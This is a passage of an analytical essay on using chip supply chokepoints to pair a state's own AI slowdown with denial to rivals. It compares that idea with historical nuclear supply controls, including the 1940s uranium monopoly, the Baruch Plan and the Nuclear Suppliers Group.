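# Chip chokepoints as leverage for a state that slows its own AI, compared with nuclear supply controls

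## The claim and the terms it rests on

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time and the work of building them, depends on specialised chips that very few companies can make. Those companies and their suppliers are mostly in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Since October 2022 the US government has used this concentration to keep many of the most advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China, while American companies have gone on building AI as fast as they could. A newer argument is that a state that slowed its own AI could also use this concentration to slow its rivals, by withholding chips from them.

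A state that renounces nuclear weapons normally binds only itself. It can dismantle its warheads and close its laboratories, but other states keep their own engineers, materials and reasons for wanting a bomb. A state that only slowed its own AI would have the same problem. Anthropic, a US AI company, has said that a meaningful slowdown would need well-resourced labs in several countries to agree. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes this statement to explain why the race cannot slow down. A state that also controlled chip supplies might be able to slow AI in other countries.

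Restraint is a state's decision to slow, limit or give up its own development of a technology. Denial is withholding the goods, services or knowledge that others need to develop it. Restraint with denial means doing both, so that others slow as well.

### Why frontier models need computing power

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. To train a model, a developer feeds it text, images or other data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Training a frontier model occupies tens of thousands of chips at once. Running the finished model for users also takes compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how governments could steer AI through its hardware, reports that by 2024 running models took more compute in total than training them. Researchers also need chips to test ideas before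 a large training run.

Developers buy so much compute because more compute has produced better models. Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, while the amount a given sum could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers spent more to make up the difference. Researchers have also found scaling laws, which are regular curves showing how a model's errors fall as compute, data and model size grow. These curves describe average error in, for example, predicting the next word, and are less reliable for predicting success at a particular task.

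Compute is easier to deny to others than the other ingredients of AI. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, and a chip that one user occupies is unavailable to everyone else, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. But better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, so *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that controls may affect when a state reaches an ability more than whether it does. A trained model is also a file, and anyone who obtains it can run a copy on far fewer chips than the training took.

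### From chip design to data centre

To make an AI chip, engineers first design it, using specialised software to lay out billions of microscopic switches. Nvidia, the US company that dominates this step, owns no chip factories and orders its chips from companies that do.

The factory then transfers the design to a disc of silicon by lithography. A machine projects a pattern of ultraviolet light onto a light-sensitive coating, the factory etches the pattern into the surface, and the cycle repeats for each layer. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), while the newest use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), whose much shorter wavelength prints finer patterns in fewer steps. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which took decades to develop. A factory without them can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times with DUV, but less efficiently.

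Fabrication means this whole factory stage, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, does most of it for the most advanced AI chips. The industry labels each generation of the process with a length in nanometres, such as 7 nm. The labels no longer match any measurement on the chip, but a smaller number still means a more advanced process. A processor on its own would sit idle much of the time for lack of data, so manufacturers stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and mount the stacks beside the processor in an assembly step called packaging.

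The finished chips go to data centres, where operators link them with fast networks. A few developers own their data centres, but most rent from cloud companies. Customers can rent compute in a data centre abroad without receiving the chips, which is called remote access.

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that few suppliers can perform and that buyers cannot soon replace. A state that controls several chokepoints can choose which to restrict, and that choice affects how quickly the buyer feels the restriction. A ban on chip sales affects the buyer as soon as it needs more chips, although those already delivered keep working. A ban on lithography machines affects the buyer later, when it tries to make its own chips. A cloud company can disconnect a customer the same day.

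### Enrichment, the nuclear counterpart

Uranium from a mine consists almost wholly of uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the kind that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, to roughly 3 to 5 per cent for most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for weapons. Most plants do it with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards. The same kind of machine serves both purposes, so analysts watch a state's breakout time: the shortest time in which it could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. (Plutonium, which comes from reactors, offers a second route.)

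In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) liken AI chips to uranium, a material whose holders could limit the spread of nuclear weapons. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* offers a more precise comparison, in which chips correspond to centrifuges, because they do the processing, and data centres to enrichment plants. This comparison fits denial better because a supplier that withholds chips, like one that withholds centrifuges, is withholding the means of production rather than the raw material.

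Chips look easier to deny than nuclear goods in one respect, because some steps in the chip supply chain have only one manufacturer. Each sensitive item on the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of 48 governments that agree on common conditions for nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59. In other respects chips look harder to deny. Uranium gives off radiation that inspectors can measure, but chips emit nothing that inspectors could detect at a border. A leaked AI model also has no real nuclear equivalent, because a copied model works, while plans for a bomb have often not been enough to build one.

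### What an export control does

An export control is a legal rule that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security grants or refuses these licences. Chung's *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* describes the bureau's main tools for controlling chip exports. Item-based rules require a licence for chips above a set level of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed. The Entity List restricts what named companies and institutes can buy. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or tools, so it can cover a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese buyer.

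Export rules cover shipments of goods, so they apply poorly to a customer who uses chips remotely and receives none. Chung therefore counts remote access as a loophole, but also sees an opportunity in it, because a state whose companies lease computing time to a rival instead of selling it chips keeps the power to end the lease.

An export control does not restrict the exporting state's own developers, who can still buy as many chips as they can pay for. Restraint would require a separate domestic measure, and a state can deny chips to other countries for decades without adopting one.

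### Weaponised interdependence

Political scientists call this kind of power weaponized interdependence. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that traffic in global networks of money, data and goods gathers at a few hubs. Firms tend to connect where many others already have, because a service with more users is worth more and a central supplier learns faster. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or limit others' use of it (the chokepoint effect). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the condition by the bargaining advantage it gives over others in the network.

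To turn a central position in a network into leverage, a state needs legal or physical control of the hub and domestic institutions that can use it. If the hubs lie in several countries, those countries have to cooperate. These conditions explain why the two cases that Farrell and Newman study came out differently. SWIFT, a service near Brussels through which banks exchange payment messages, gave the United States and its European allies a chokepoint as long as they agreed. The United States could also gather information over the internet, but it lacked the domestic institutions to cut other states off. Neither case involves chips, and Farrell and Newman mention supply chains only as an area where anecdotal evidence pointed the same way. Their theory therefore gives a reason to expect leverage over chips but doesn't measure it.

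Earlier scholars expected such leverage to fade. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that dependence tends to run both ways and that lopsided networks even out over time. Britain's experience before the First World War gives them some support, because Britain dominated submarine telegraph cables and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

CoCom is a closer precedent. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used this committee to withhold military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc from 1949 until 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of what CoCom implies for today's controls on China, cites a 1978 estimate that controls on electronics had contributed to a US lead of about two to five years. The estimate calls for some caution because it came from the official who ran the Pentagon's export controls. Shortly afterwards the CIA reported that weak enforcement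 had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. Soviet industry also made poor use of the technology it obtained, so it is hard to say how much of the gap the controls caused. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that even in a case as favourable as chips, targets adapt and coalitions weaken over the years.

### The five conditions

For restraint with denial to work as its supporters hope, five things have to be true together:

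1. The input is essential. Without it, nobody can build frontier AI at anything like the same pace.
2. Few suppliers make it.
3. Those suppliers act together.
4. Buyers cannot soon replace it or get round the ban.
5. The time gained exceeds the lead that slowing gives up.

An input can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Uranium ore is essential to a bomb, yet many countries mine it. The conditions are also matters of degree, so a ban that would fail after ten years may be enough for a state that needs it to last two. Meeting one condition more fully can weaken another, since a tighter ban increases the reward for a supplier who sells anyway and gives the buyer more reason to build its own industry.

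The first four conditions would apply to almost any embargo, but the last is specific to combining restraint with denial. Suppose a state leads its nearest rival by *L* months, slows its own work by *R* months, and delays the rival by *D* months through denial. Its new lead is *L* + *D* − *R*. The condition holds if *D* is larger than *R*, because the state then ends up further ahead than it began. If *D* is smaller than *R*, the lead shrinks, and the rival overtakes the state once *R* exceeds *L* + *D*. For example, a hypothetical state with a six-month lead that slowed by twelve months while denial delayed its rival by nine would have three months left.

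*D* can include only future delay, because a lead measured today already includes the effects of past controls, and adding them again would count them twice. The sum also shows why restraint with denial is riskier than denial alone. If a ban leaks, a state that has kept building at full speed can still rely on its own progress, but one that has also slowed may lose its lead.

### Denial to win and denial to slow

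A ban on selling EUV machines has the same wording whether the state wants to use its lead to win a race or to make slowing down safe.

The aim of denial to win is to enlarge a lead. Chung takes this approach, as did Chhabra (2025), who told a US Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf that chips and chipmaking tools were the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly wrote that export controls keep democracies at the forefront of AI but do not excuse their companies from building better models.

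Denial to slow treats a lead as time a state can use to slow its own AI development. In an Axios interview that Finviz republished, Amodei said that cutting off China's chip supply would provide "the time and the buffer" to deal with AI's dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then called for slower growth in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up, and judged that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also promised in that essay that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. He had already told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that worry about racing and support for export controls "aren't really opposed".

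A state's motives for denying chips are hard to observe, so its conduct is a better guide. A state that denies chips in order to slow AI development has to restrain its own developers too. It also has a reason, at least in principle, to relax the ban for a rival that verifiably slows down, whereas a state that wants to win has none. Either kind of state could also want to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, an aim that Hendrycks and colleagues hold and that Washington and Beijing could share.

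The country being denied chips may not care about any of this. Amodei's essay also asked Washington not to sell advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. A government that expects denial to continue whatever it does gains nothing by slowing its own AI in return.

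No state has yet denied chips to others so that it can slow its own AI. The United States restricts chips without slowing its own development. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that within days of Amodei's proposal President Trump cast the push for a slowdown as a conspiracy that benefits China, Chinese state media described it as containment, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option. Two weeks later six US companies signed a White House accord on AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe it as a set of voluntary safety commitments, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead while the companies police themselves.

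Any conclusion about combining restraint with denial is therefore an inference from cases that contain only part of that combination. States that renounced weapons practised restraint, and their histories show what, if anything, they could have withheld from others. Nuclear suppliers practised denial long enough for scholars to compare the results across many buyers. For chips, there are data on who makes what, the results of US controls since 2022, and the reactions of China and the other supplier countries. There is no record of exchanging lead for time, only estimates.

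## What supplies the states that gave up weapons could withhold

Some states that gave up nuclear weapons had nothing to withhold that a rival needed. Others mined uranium or owned enrichment technology, and a few of them set conditions on sales. The United States went furthest when, between 1944 and 1946, it tried to gain control of the world's uranium supply and then offered to give up the atomic bomb.

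### States with little that a rival needed

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly enlarged its own programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that Soviet officials had not believed the American renunciation. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

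Washington could have withheld very little that a Soviet biological weapons program needed. Anthrax and plague bacteria occur in nature, vaccine makers use much the same fermenters as a weapons plant, and the Soviet Union trained its own microbiologists. American officials had seen the difficulty of control long before the 1972 convention, which had no inspectors. In August 1946, according to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946), a US negotiator named Hancock told the military that the United States could propose only "a mere convention" because there was no known means of controlling biological warfare.

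When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads and Kazakhstan about 1,400, but Moscow held the launch codes. Both states had sent all of the warheads to Russia by 1996. The warheads were the main thing Ukraine could withhold, and it traded them for reactor fuel, money and the security assurances of the 1994 Budapest Memorandum. That leverage ended with the last shipment, and it had never limited Russia's own arsenal. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Kazakhstan did keep weapons material out of third parties' hands. In 1994 it sold about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to the United States, which feared that Iran might buy it. Kazakhstan also had large uranium mines, but Russia already owned thousands of warheads and didn't need the ore to make more.

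South Africa and Sweden had more uranium to offer. General Leslie Groves (1945) estimated in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, a secret survey of the world's uranium, that South Africa had 60 per cent of the large lower-grade deposits that companies could soon have mined and Sweden had 40 per cent.

South Africa and Sweden could in principle have withheld uranium when they gave up their weapons programmes, but no state they feared still needed it. South Africa built six uranium bombs using its own enrichment process. It dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It still exported uranium, but no neighbour was building a bomb. Sweden worked towards a bomb from 1945 and gave up in the 1960s. In 1945 it refused to grant the United States and Britain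 rights over its ore, but it did put exports under state control. By the time Sweden stopped, the Soviet Union had been making bombs for over a decade with uranium from elsewhere.

### Exporters that set conditions

Canada had the knowledge and materials to try for a bomb after the Second World War and chose not to, although it sold uranium for American and British weapons until 1965. It also exported reactors, and India used one of them, a research reactor, to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in May 1974. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days. It then tightened its terms for all buyers, and from the end of 1976 it supplied only states that had joined the NPT or accepted equivalent inspection of all their nuclear work. To enforce the new terms, Canada withheld uranium from Japan and the European Community for much of 1977.

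Japan and the Europeans accepted Canada's terms because they wanted fuel for power stations and inspection was a small burden. India rejected the terms, finished its Canadian-designed power reactors by itself, years late, and tested more bombs in 1998. Canada's cutoff slowed India's reactor building but did not end the weapons programme that had prompted it.

Australia's record is similar. It considered building a bomb before it ratified the NPT in 1973, and in 1977 it adopted conditions on uranium exports much like Canada's. In the mid-1980s it also withheld uranium from France to protest French nuclear tests in the Pacific. France had other suppliers and kept testing, and Australia resumed sales in 1986. For decades Australia refused to sell uranium to India because India had not joined the NPT. It signed a supply agreement with India in 2014, although India still had nuclear weapons and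 had not joined the treaty.

The Netherlands and West Germany owned something scarcer than ore. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, and the Netherlands never built any. Under a treaty of 1970 they and Britain founded Urenco, a company that enriches uranium with centrifuges, and each partner gained a say over any transfer of the technology. When West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil a complete nuclear fuel industry, its partners' objections kept centrifuges out of the deal. Brazil received a less efficient German process instead, and its navy then developed centrifuges in secret. (Pakistan got round the partners' veto by theft.)

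In March 1998, Ukraine similarly withdrew from a contract to supply turbines for the reactor that Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran. The United States had pressed Ukraine to withdraw and offered nuclear cooperation in return. Russia made the turbines itself, and Bushehr began producing electricity in 2011. The delay had many causes. Turbines were also a poor chokepoint because Iran's enrichment programme did not depend on them.

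These exporters did both forgo weapons and withhold some supplies. But Canada and Australia had given up the idea of a bomb before they tightened their export terms, and neither was trying to hold back a competitor while it paused its own work. Each also controlled only part of its market.

### Buying up the world's uranium

The United States came much closer to controlling a whole market. In 1944 it and Britain founded the Combined Development Trust to buy up uranium and thorium, which reactors can turn into another bomb material. Groves ran both the Trust and the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), he first had to find out where the ore was. Staff went through tens of thousands of documents and compiled information on more than fifty countries. To hide the spending from Congress,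 the project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account.

The most important source was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, whose ore was exceptionally rich. Belgium granted the Trust exclusive rights to the mine's output in 1945. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, from December of that year, records that Groves hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years, which would have left little for any later buyer. The minutes also record that the Trust was seeking complete control of Portugal's uranium, that British negotiators had secured control of exports of thorium-bearing sand from Travancore, in India, and that Brazil had agreed to sell its own. The committee reaffirmed the aim of exclusive control over every deposit, at least until a wider arrangement gave adequate assurance about other powers.

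Groves wrote to the committee that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of the output of the countries then producing uranium. But by his figures they held only 35 per cent of the large low-grade deposits that someone might open, regardless of cost, after ten years or more. Russia and Argentina held the rest. He also wrote that complete control was impossible, and that Russia probably could not use its ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

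Even this small coalition had disagreements over payment and allocation. The Congo's mining company wanted payment protected by a gold clause, which American law forbade, so the United States paid a 15 per cent premium on its share instead. During the war, all the Trust's uranium went to American bombs. In the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*, the British members complained that this policy left Britain with no reserve.

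### How long the Soviet bomb would take

Forecasters estimated the whole time the Soviet Union would need and did not usually separate out the delay from the ore shortage. The shortage was one reason for long estimates. In the previous section's sum, they were guessing at *L* + *D*, the existing lead plus the delay from denial.

According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Groves's estimate of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb rose from up to ten years in September 1945 to 5 to 20 years in October and 15 to 20 years in November. American industrialists encouraged this confidence. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that Rafferty, of the chemical company Union Carbide, estimated that the Soviets would need at least ten years for a gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through very fine barriers.

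The CIA expected a Soviet bomb sooner, but its forecasts were still too late. In October 1946 its analysts predicted one between 1950 and 1953 (Steury, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, 2005). They then drifted towards the later date because they expected scarce ore and controls on equipment to slow the Soviet programme. In July 1948 the CIA told President Truman, in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), that earlier figures for Soviet uranium reserves had been too low. It raised the number of bombs it expected by 1955 but kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first one.

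Some of the bomb project's own scientists judged Soviet uranium supplies more accurately. The *Franck Report*, which a committee under the physicist James Franck sent to the Secretary of War in June 1945, warned against relying on a monopoly of raw materials. It argued that the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the earth's land, very likely had large reserves, and that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. Leo Szilard, a physicist on the project, recalls in *Reminiscences* that he made the same case that year to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. Byrnes replied that, according to Groves, there was no uranium in Russia. Szilard answered that prospectors had looked only for rich ore, because they wanted radium and poor ore did not pay, but a bomb programme could use poor ore too.

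The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Stalin ordered a crash programme.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

The Soviet Union was short of uranium during the Second World War. Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, reports that the industry had only 1.5 tons of uranium at the end of 1940 and that large searches in 1943 and 1944 found nothing new. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, reports that the main Soviet atomic laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide in May 1945. The first Soviet research reactor would need 46 tons of uranium, and the first plutonium production reactor would need 150.

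Soviet physicists made up the shortfall with uranium from Germany. Two of them, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, followed a company's shipping records to a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone had ten towns of that name, and in the tenth they found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in barrels at a leather tannery. In all, the search teams sent home about 300 tons of uranium compounds. Germany had acquired some of its uranium from the Belgian Congo, so the Trust had gained control of the mine after part of its output had left.

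New mines in Czechoslovakia and East Germany followed. Chernyshev (2025) calculates in *Role of Academy of Sciences in Atomic Project* that about 73 per cent of the natural uranium the Soviet Union had by 1949 came from abroad. The forecasters had counted the Soviet Union's known deposits but given too little weight to the territory its army had just occupied.

Stalin also disregarded the cost of the programme, which Groves had thought unlikely. The secret police put prisoners to work in the uranium mines. Gordin argues that Groves correctly identified the obstacles that most slowed the Soviet programme, including the uranium shortage and ruined heavy industry, but judged them by what a normal economy could bear. Soviet spies also helped, as did knowing after Hiroshima that a bomb would work.

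Rafferty's ten-year estimate was for enrichment, which the first Soviet bomb did not need. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, had decided in 1943 to concentrate on plutonium, which can be produced without an enrichment plant. Even the diffusion plant took only about four years from the decision to build it to its first product, in November 1949.

Faith in the ore monopoly also led analysts to dismiss good evidence. In December 1946, a German chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld was making large amounts of very pure calcium, a metal that separates uranium from its ore. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, which Steury notes could have yielded up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts saw that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they concluded that such a programme could not be running because their estimate of Soviet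 ore was too small to support it.

The time gained by denial depends on how long the uranium shortage delayed the Soviet bomb. Chernyshev, a physicist at a Russian weapons laboratory who writes in celebration of the project, argues that an earlier decision to build the bomb would hardly have sped it up, because there was no uranium to work with. The Soviets originally planned a test for 1947. If that plan was ever realistic, the shortage delayed the bomb by at most about two years, since the reactor and the plutonium plants also took time. Two accounts that both rely on Khariton and Kurchatov disagree about how much time the German uranium saved. In Oleynikov's account, Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying one year, while Chernyshev quotes "several years". One year seems more accurate, because mines under Soviet control were producing on an industrial scale by 1948.

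A delay of one or two years is considerable when the whole monopoly lasted four, but it is far less than Groves expected. If the United States had planned a ten-year halt based on the November estimate, it would have been overtaken before the halt was half over.

### The Baruch Plan

While the Trust was buying ore, the United States offered to give up the bomb. The offer grew out of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an American study of early 1946, which concluded that absolute control of uranium would be a sufficient safeguard as far as raw materials went. No chain reaction can start without uranium, and a state cannot use thorium to make a bomb unless it has uranium to start with.

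On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the US delegate, presented *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) to the United Nations. It proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and own or manage every dangerous plant. Violators would face punishment that no great power could veto. Once this system was working, states would stop making bombs and dispose of existing ones under the treaty's terms. Baruch rejected "simple renunciation", which he said had failed before. His plan combined giving up bombs with controls on the materials needed to make them, and those controls would have applied to the United States too.

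The main dispute was over the order of the steps. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a treaty that would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses Stalin's papers to show that Moscow shifted its position somewhat that autumn, when Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection. But his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's plan as a device to preserve the American monopoly. At the end of December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the plan went no further.

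Molotov's suspicion had some basis. According to the Nuclear Museum's text of the report, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the plan was proposed, or even when it began. At the private meeting of August 1946, an American admiral reminded the delegation that it had made "no definite commitment" to destroy the stockpile. Groves thought the stages would take at least five years, so the United States would have kept its bombs until 1951 or later. Hancock ruled out any compromise on the plan's basic principles. Meanwhile, by Chernyshev's figures, the American arsenal grew from 6 bombs in 1945 to 235 in 1949.

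A more generous offer might have failed too. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and Stalin had started the crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, American officials would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls because they saw large Soviet forces in Europe while their own army was shrinking. Each side wanted the other to take the irreversible step first. The ore monopoly did nothing to solve that problem, and it gave the Soviet Union a reason to find uranium quickly. Groves remarked at the August meeting that uranium's value would create "tremendous pressure to search out all possible sources of supply".

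The premise that renouncing states lacked leverage is therefore too strong. It fits the American renunciation of biological weapons well, and it fits Ukraine after the warheads had gone. But Canada, Australia and the Urenco partners did have something to withhold, and they changed the behaviour of customers who did not much want a bomb. Still, none of these states stopped its own programme while denying a determined rival something the rival still needed and could not get elsewhere. The United States had the best chance to do so, but it only offered to restrain its own programme while it denied supplies to the Soviet Union. Its experience also shows that a share of current production can overstate control of a chokepoint. The Trust held 97 per cent of production at the time, but the Soviet Union got around this with captured stocks, new mines and a willingness to pay almost any price.

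## How nuclear suppliers denied enrichment technology, and what buyers did

Canada acted almost alone when it cut off nuclear trade with India after India's nuclear test in May 1974. The United States then tried to get all the main exporters to agree on common terms, and this effort became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Its members later refused enrichment technology or enriched uranium to Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Iraq, Iran and Libya. Iraq and Libya never came close to enriching enough uranium for a bomb. The other four built working enrichment plants, though only Pakistan built a bomb. It is hard to say how much denial slowed these programmes, because most of them were also poorly managed.

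### The London meetings

The Canadian reactor behind India's test used American heavy water, which this type of reactor needs. The reactor was not under safeguards, the inspections that check whether a state is diverting nuclear material to weapons (Stewart, 2025, *Finally a functional regime*). One reason was that Canada had agreed to the sale before the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out these inspections.

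Some exporters already belonged to the Zangger Committee, which had just drawn up a list of goods that members would sell only under safeguards. But the committee's authority came from the NPT, which France had not signed. In July 1974 US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger discussed forming a new group with his planning staff. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany, and the seven countries began meeting in London in 1975.

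The suppliers soon agreed on a "trigger list" of nuclear goods and on the terms for selling them. A buyer had to promise not to make nuclear explosives, accept safeguards on what it bought, guard it against theft, and ask the supplier before enriching uranium above 20 per cent. The suppliers also agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

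The seven supplier governments could not agree on full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear work and not only the goods it imports. In September 1975 British officials believed that four of the seven supported these safeguards and that two more would accept them if France did. France refused. It considered the NPT discriminatory, and its officials told the others they did not want a CoCom for nuclear technology, so the group settled for what France would accept.

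The IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978 as *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978). By then the group had grown to fifteen governments and had stopped holding full meetings. President Carter cared most about reprocessing and had started a separate international study of it. Joseph Nye, who ran non-proliferation policy under Carter, told Stewart that the study had put off full-scope safeguards indefinitely. France also argued that another meeting would look to developing countries as if the suppliers were ganging up on them. The full group did not meet again until March 1991.

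### Pakistan and the theft from Urenco

In 1972 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job with a Dutch contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. His work gave him access to Urenco's plant at Almelo, and in 1974 he translated secret German documents on centrifuges. By Stewart's account, Khan gave Urenco's designs to Pakistan that year and went home in 1975 to run its enrichment programme. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not served the summons properly.

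Khan also knew which European companies made Urenco's parts, and Pakistan began ordering from them. It mostly bought dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses and were not covered by the trigger list. The supplier states had mentioned these "grey areas" in London but never discussed them seriously.

Britain noticed in 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, devices that control the electricity supply to a motor. Factories use them widely, but only some types suit centrifuges. British officials worried about harming ordinary trade, and a reluctant Department of Trade official did not accept until October 1978 that export control was "the only practicable way of preventing this export". Britain then approached eleven other countries that made, or might be able to make, such inverters. It did not go through the NSG, partly because the Soviet Union was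 a member and might have exploited the issue politically. According to Stewart, Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) records that the Zangger Committee did not add more detail on centrifuge equipment to its list until February 1984.

The suppliers had more success with plutonium. France cancelled the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan under American pressure, and Pakistan's first reactor for making bomb plutonium did not start up until 1998. By then Pakistan no longer needed plutonium for a bomb. Khan's laboratory had produced weapons-grade uranium in the first half of the 1980s, and most accounts date a usable bomb to the middle of that decade, about ten years after his return. China, which did not join the NSG until 2004, also helped Pakistan. Khan later wrote that China had provided a bomb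 design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons.

Pakistan had centrifuges running within about three years, so denial can't have delayed that stage by much. It may have caused longer delays later, when A. Q. Khan needed parts by the thousand, but historians don't agree on how much. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier who wrote a history of the programme, describes both the foreign embargoes and a bitter rivalry between A. Q. Khan's laboratory and the country's atomic energy commission. The case is also a weak test of what suppliers could have done together, because they had stopped meeting. Stewart thinks that if they had continued, they would probably have used the group to coordinate controls on dual-use goods.

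### Argentina and Brazil

In 1978 the United States passed a law requiring full-scope safeguards for its nuclear exports. Argentina and Brazil had not joined the NPT and would not accept such safeguards, so they lost access to American enriched uranium.

Argentina began building an enrichment plant in secret that same year and announced its success in November 1983. Argentine officials said they built it because of the American cutoff. The plant used gaseous diffusion and never produced much. Denial seems to have created the programme it was meant to prevent, although Argentina's military government also had other reasons for wanting nuclear independence.

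Brazil's navy started work on centrifuges around 1979, after Urenco's partners refused to let the country buy them. It first enriched uranium in 1982 and announced this in 1987. The navy had no stolen plans on the scale of Khan's, but Brazil had trained engineers and a large manufacturing industry.

Neither Argentina nor Brazil built a bomb, and historians credit politics more than supply shortages. Both were short of money in the 1980s, and their new civilian governments gradually stopped treating each other as a nuclear threat. In 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants, together with the IAEA. Both countries still have enrichment technology.

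### Iraq and the rules of 1992

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards on the nuclear facilities it declared, but it started a secret enrichment programme after Israel bombed its French-built research reactor in June 1981. No supplier would sell it an enrichment plant. Iraq spent much of the decade on electromagnetic separation, a wasteful method used in the Manhattan Project that required few goods on the trigger list. From about 1988, German engineers who had worked on Urenco's centrifuges sold Iraq drawings and advice, the second time that people in the suppliers' own industry had leaked enrichment secrets.

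When the Gulf War began in January 1991, Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for about nine years and still did not have enough for a bomb. Two studies mainly blame the Iraqi state. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that authoritarian rulers demoralise their scientists and set them impossible deadlines. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016), a history based partly on Iraqi sources, describes institutions too weak to supervise the work or settle on priorities. Denial still pushed Iraq towards a less efficient method, but the existing controls had not stopped Iraq from buying dual-use goods and using them to make items on the trigger list.

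IAEA inspectors uncovered the programme after the war, and the suppliers met again in The Hague in March 1991. A working group then drew up a list of dual-use goods in four meetings over nine months. Its American chair, Carlton Thorne, later said that members had known about the problem long before Iraq, but that the war gave them the support they needed to agree quickly.

In Warsaw in April 1992, the group adopted the list and made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, which members had disagreed about for seventeen years. France had decided to join the NPT and no longer objected. Members also began to notify each other when they refused an export of dual-use goods. A government that receives an application for the same goods must consult the one that refused before it approves the sale, so that a buyer cannot simply go from one supplier to the next.

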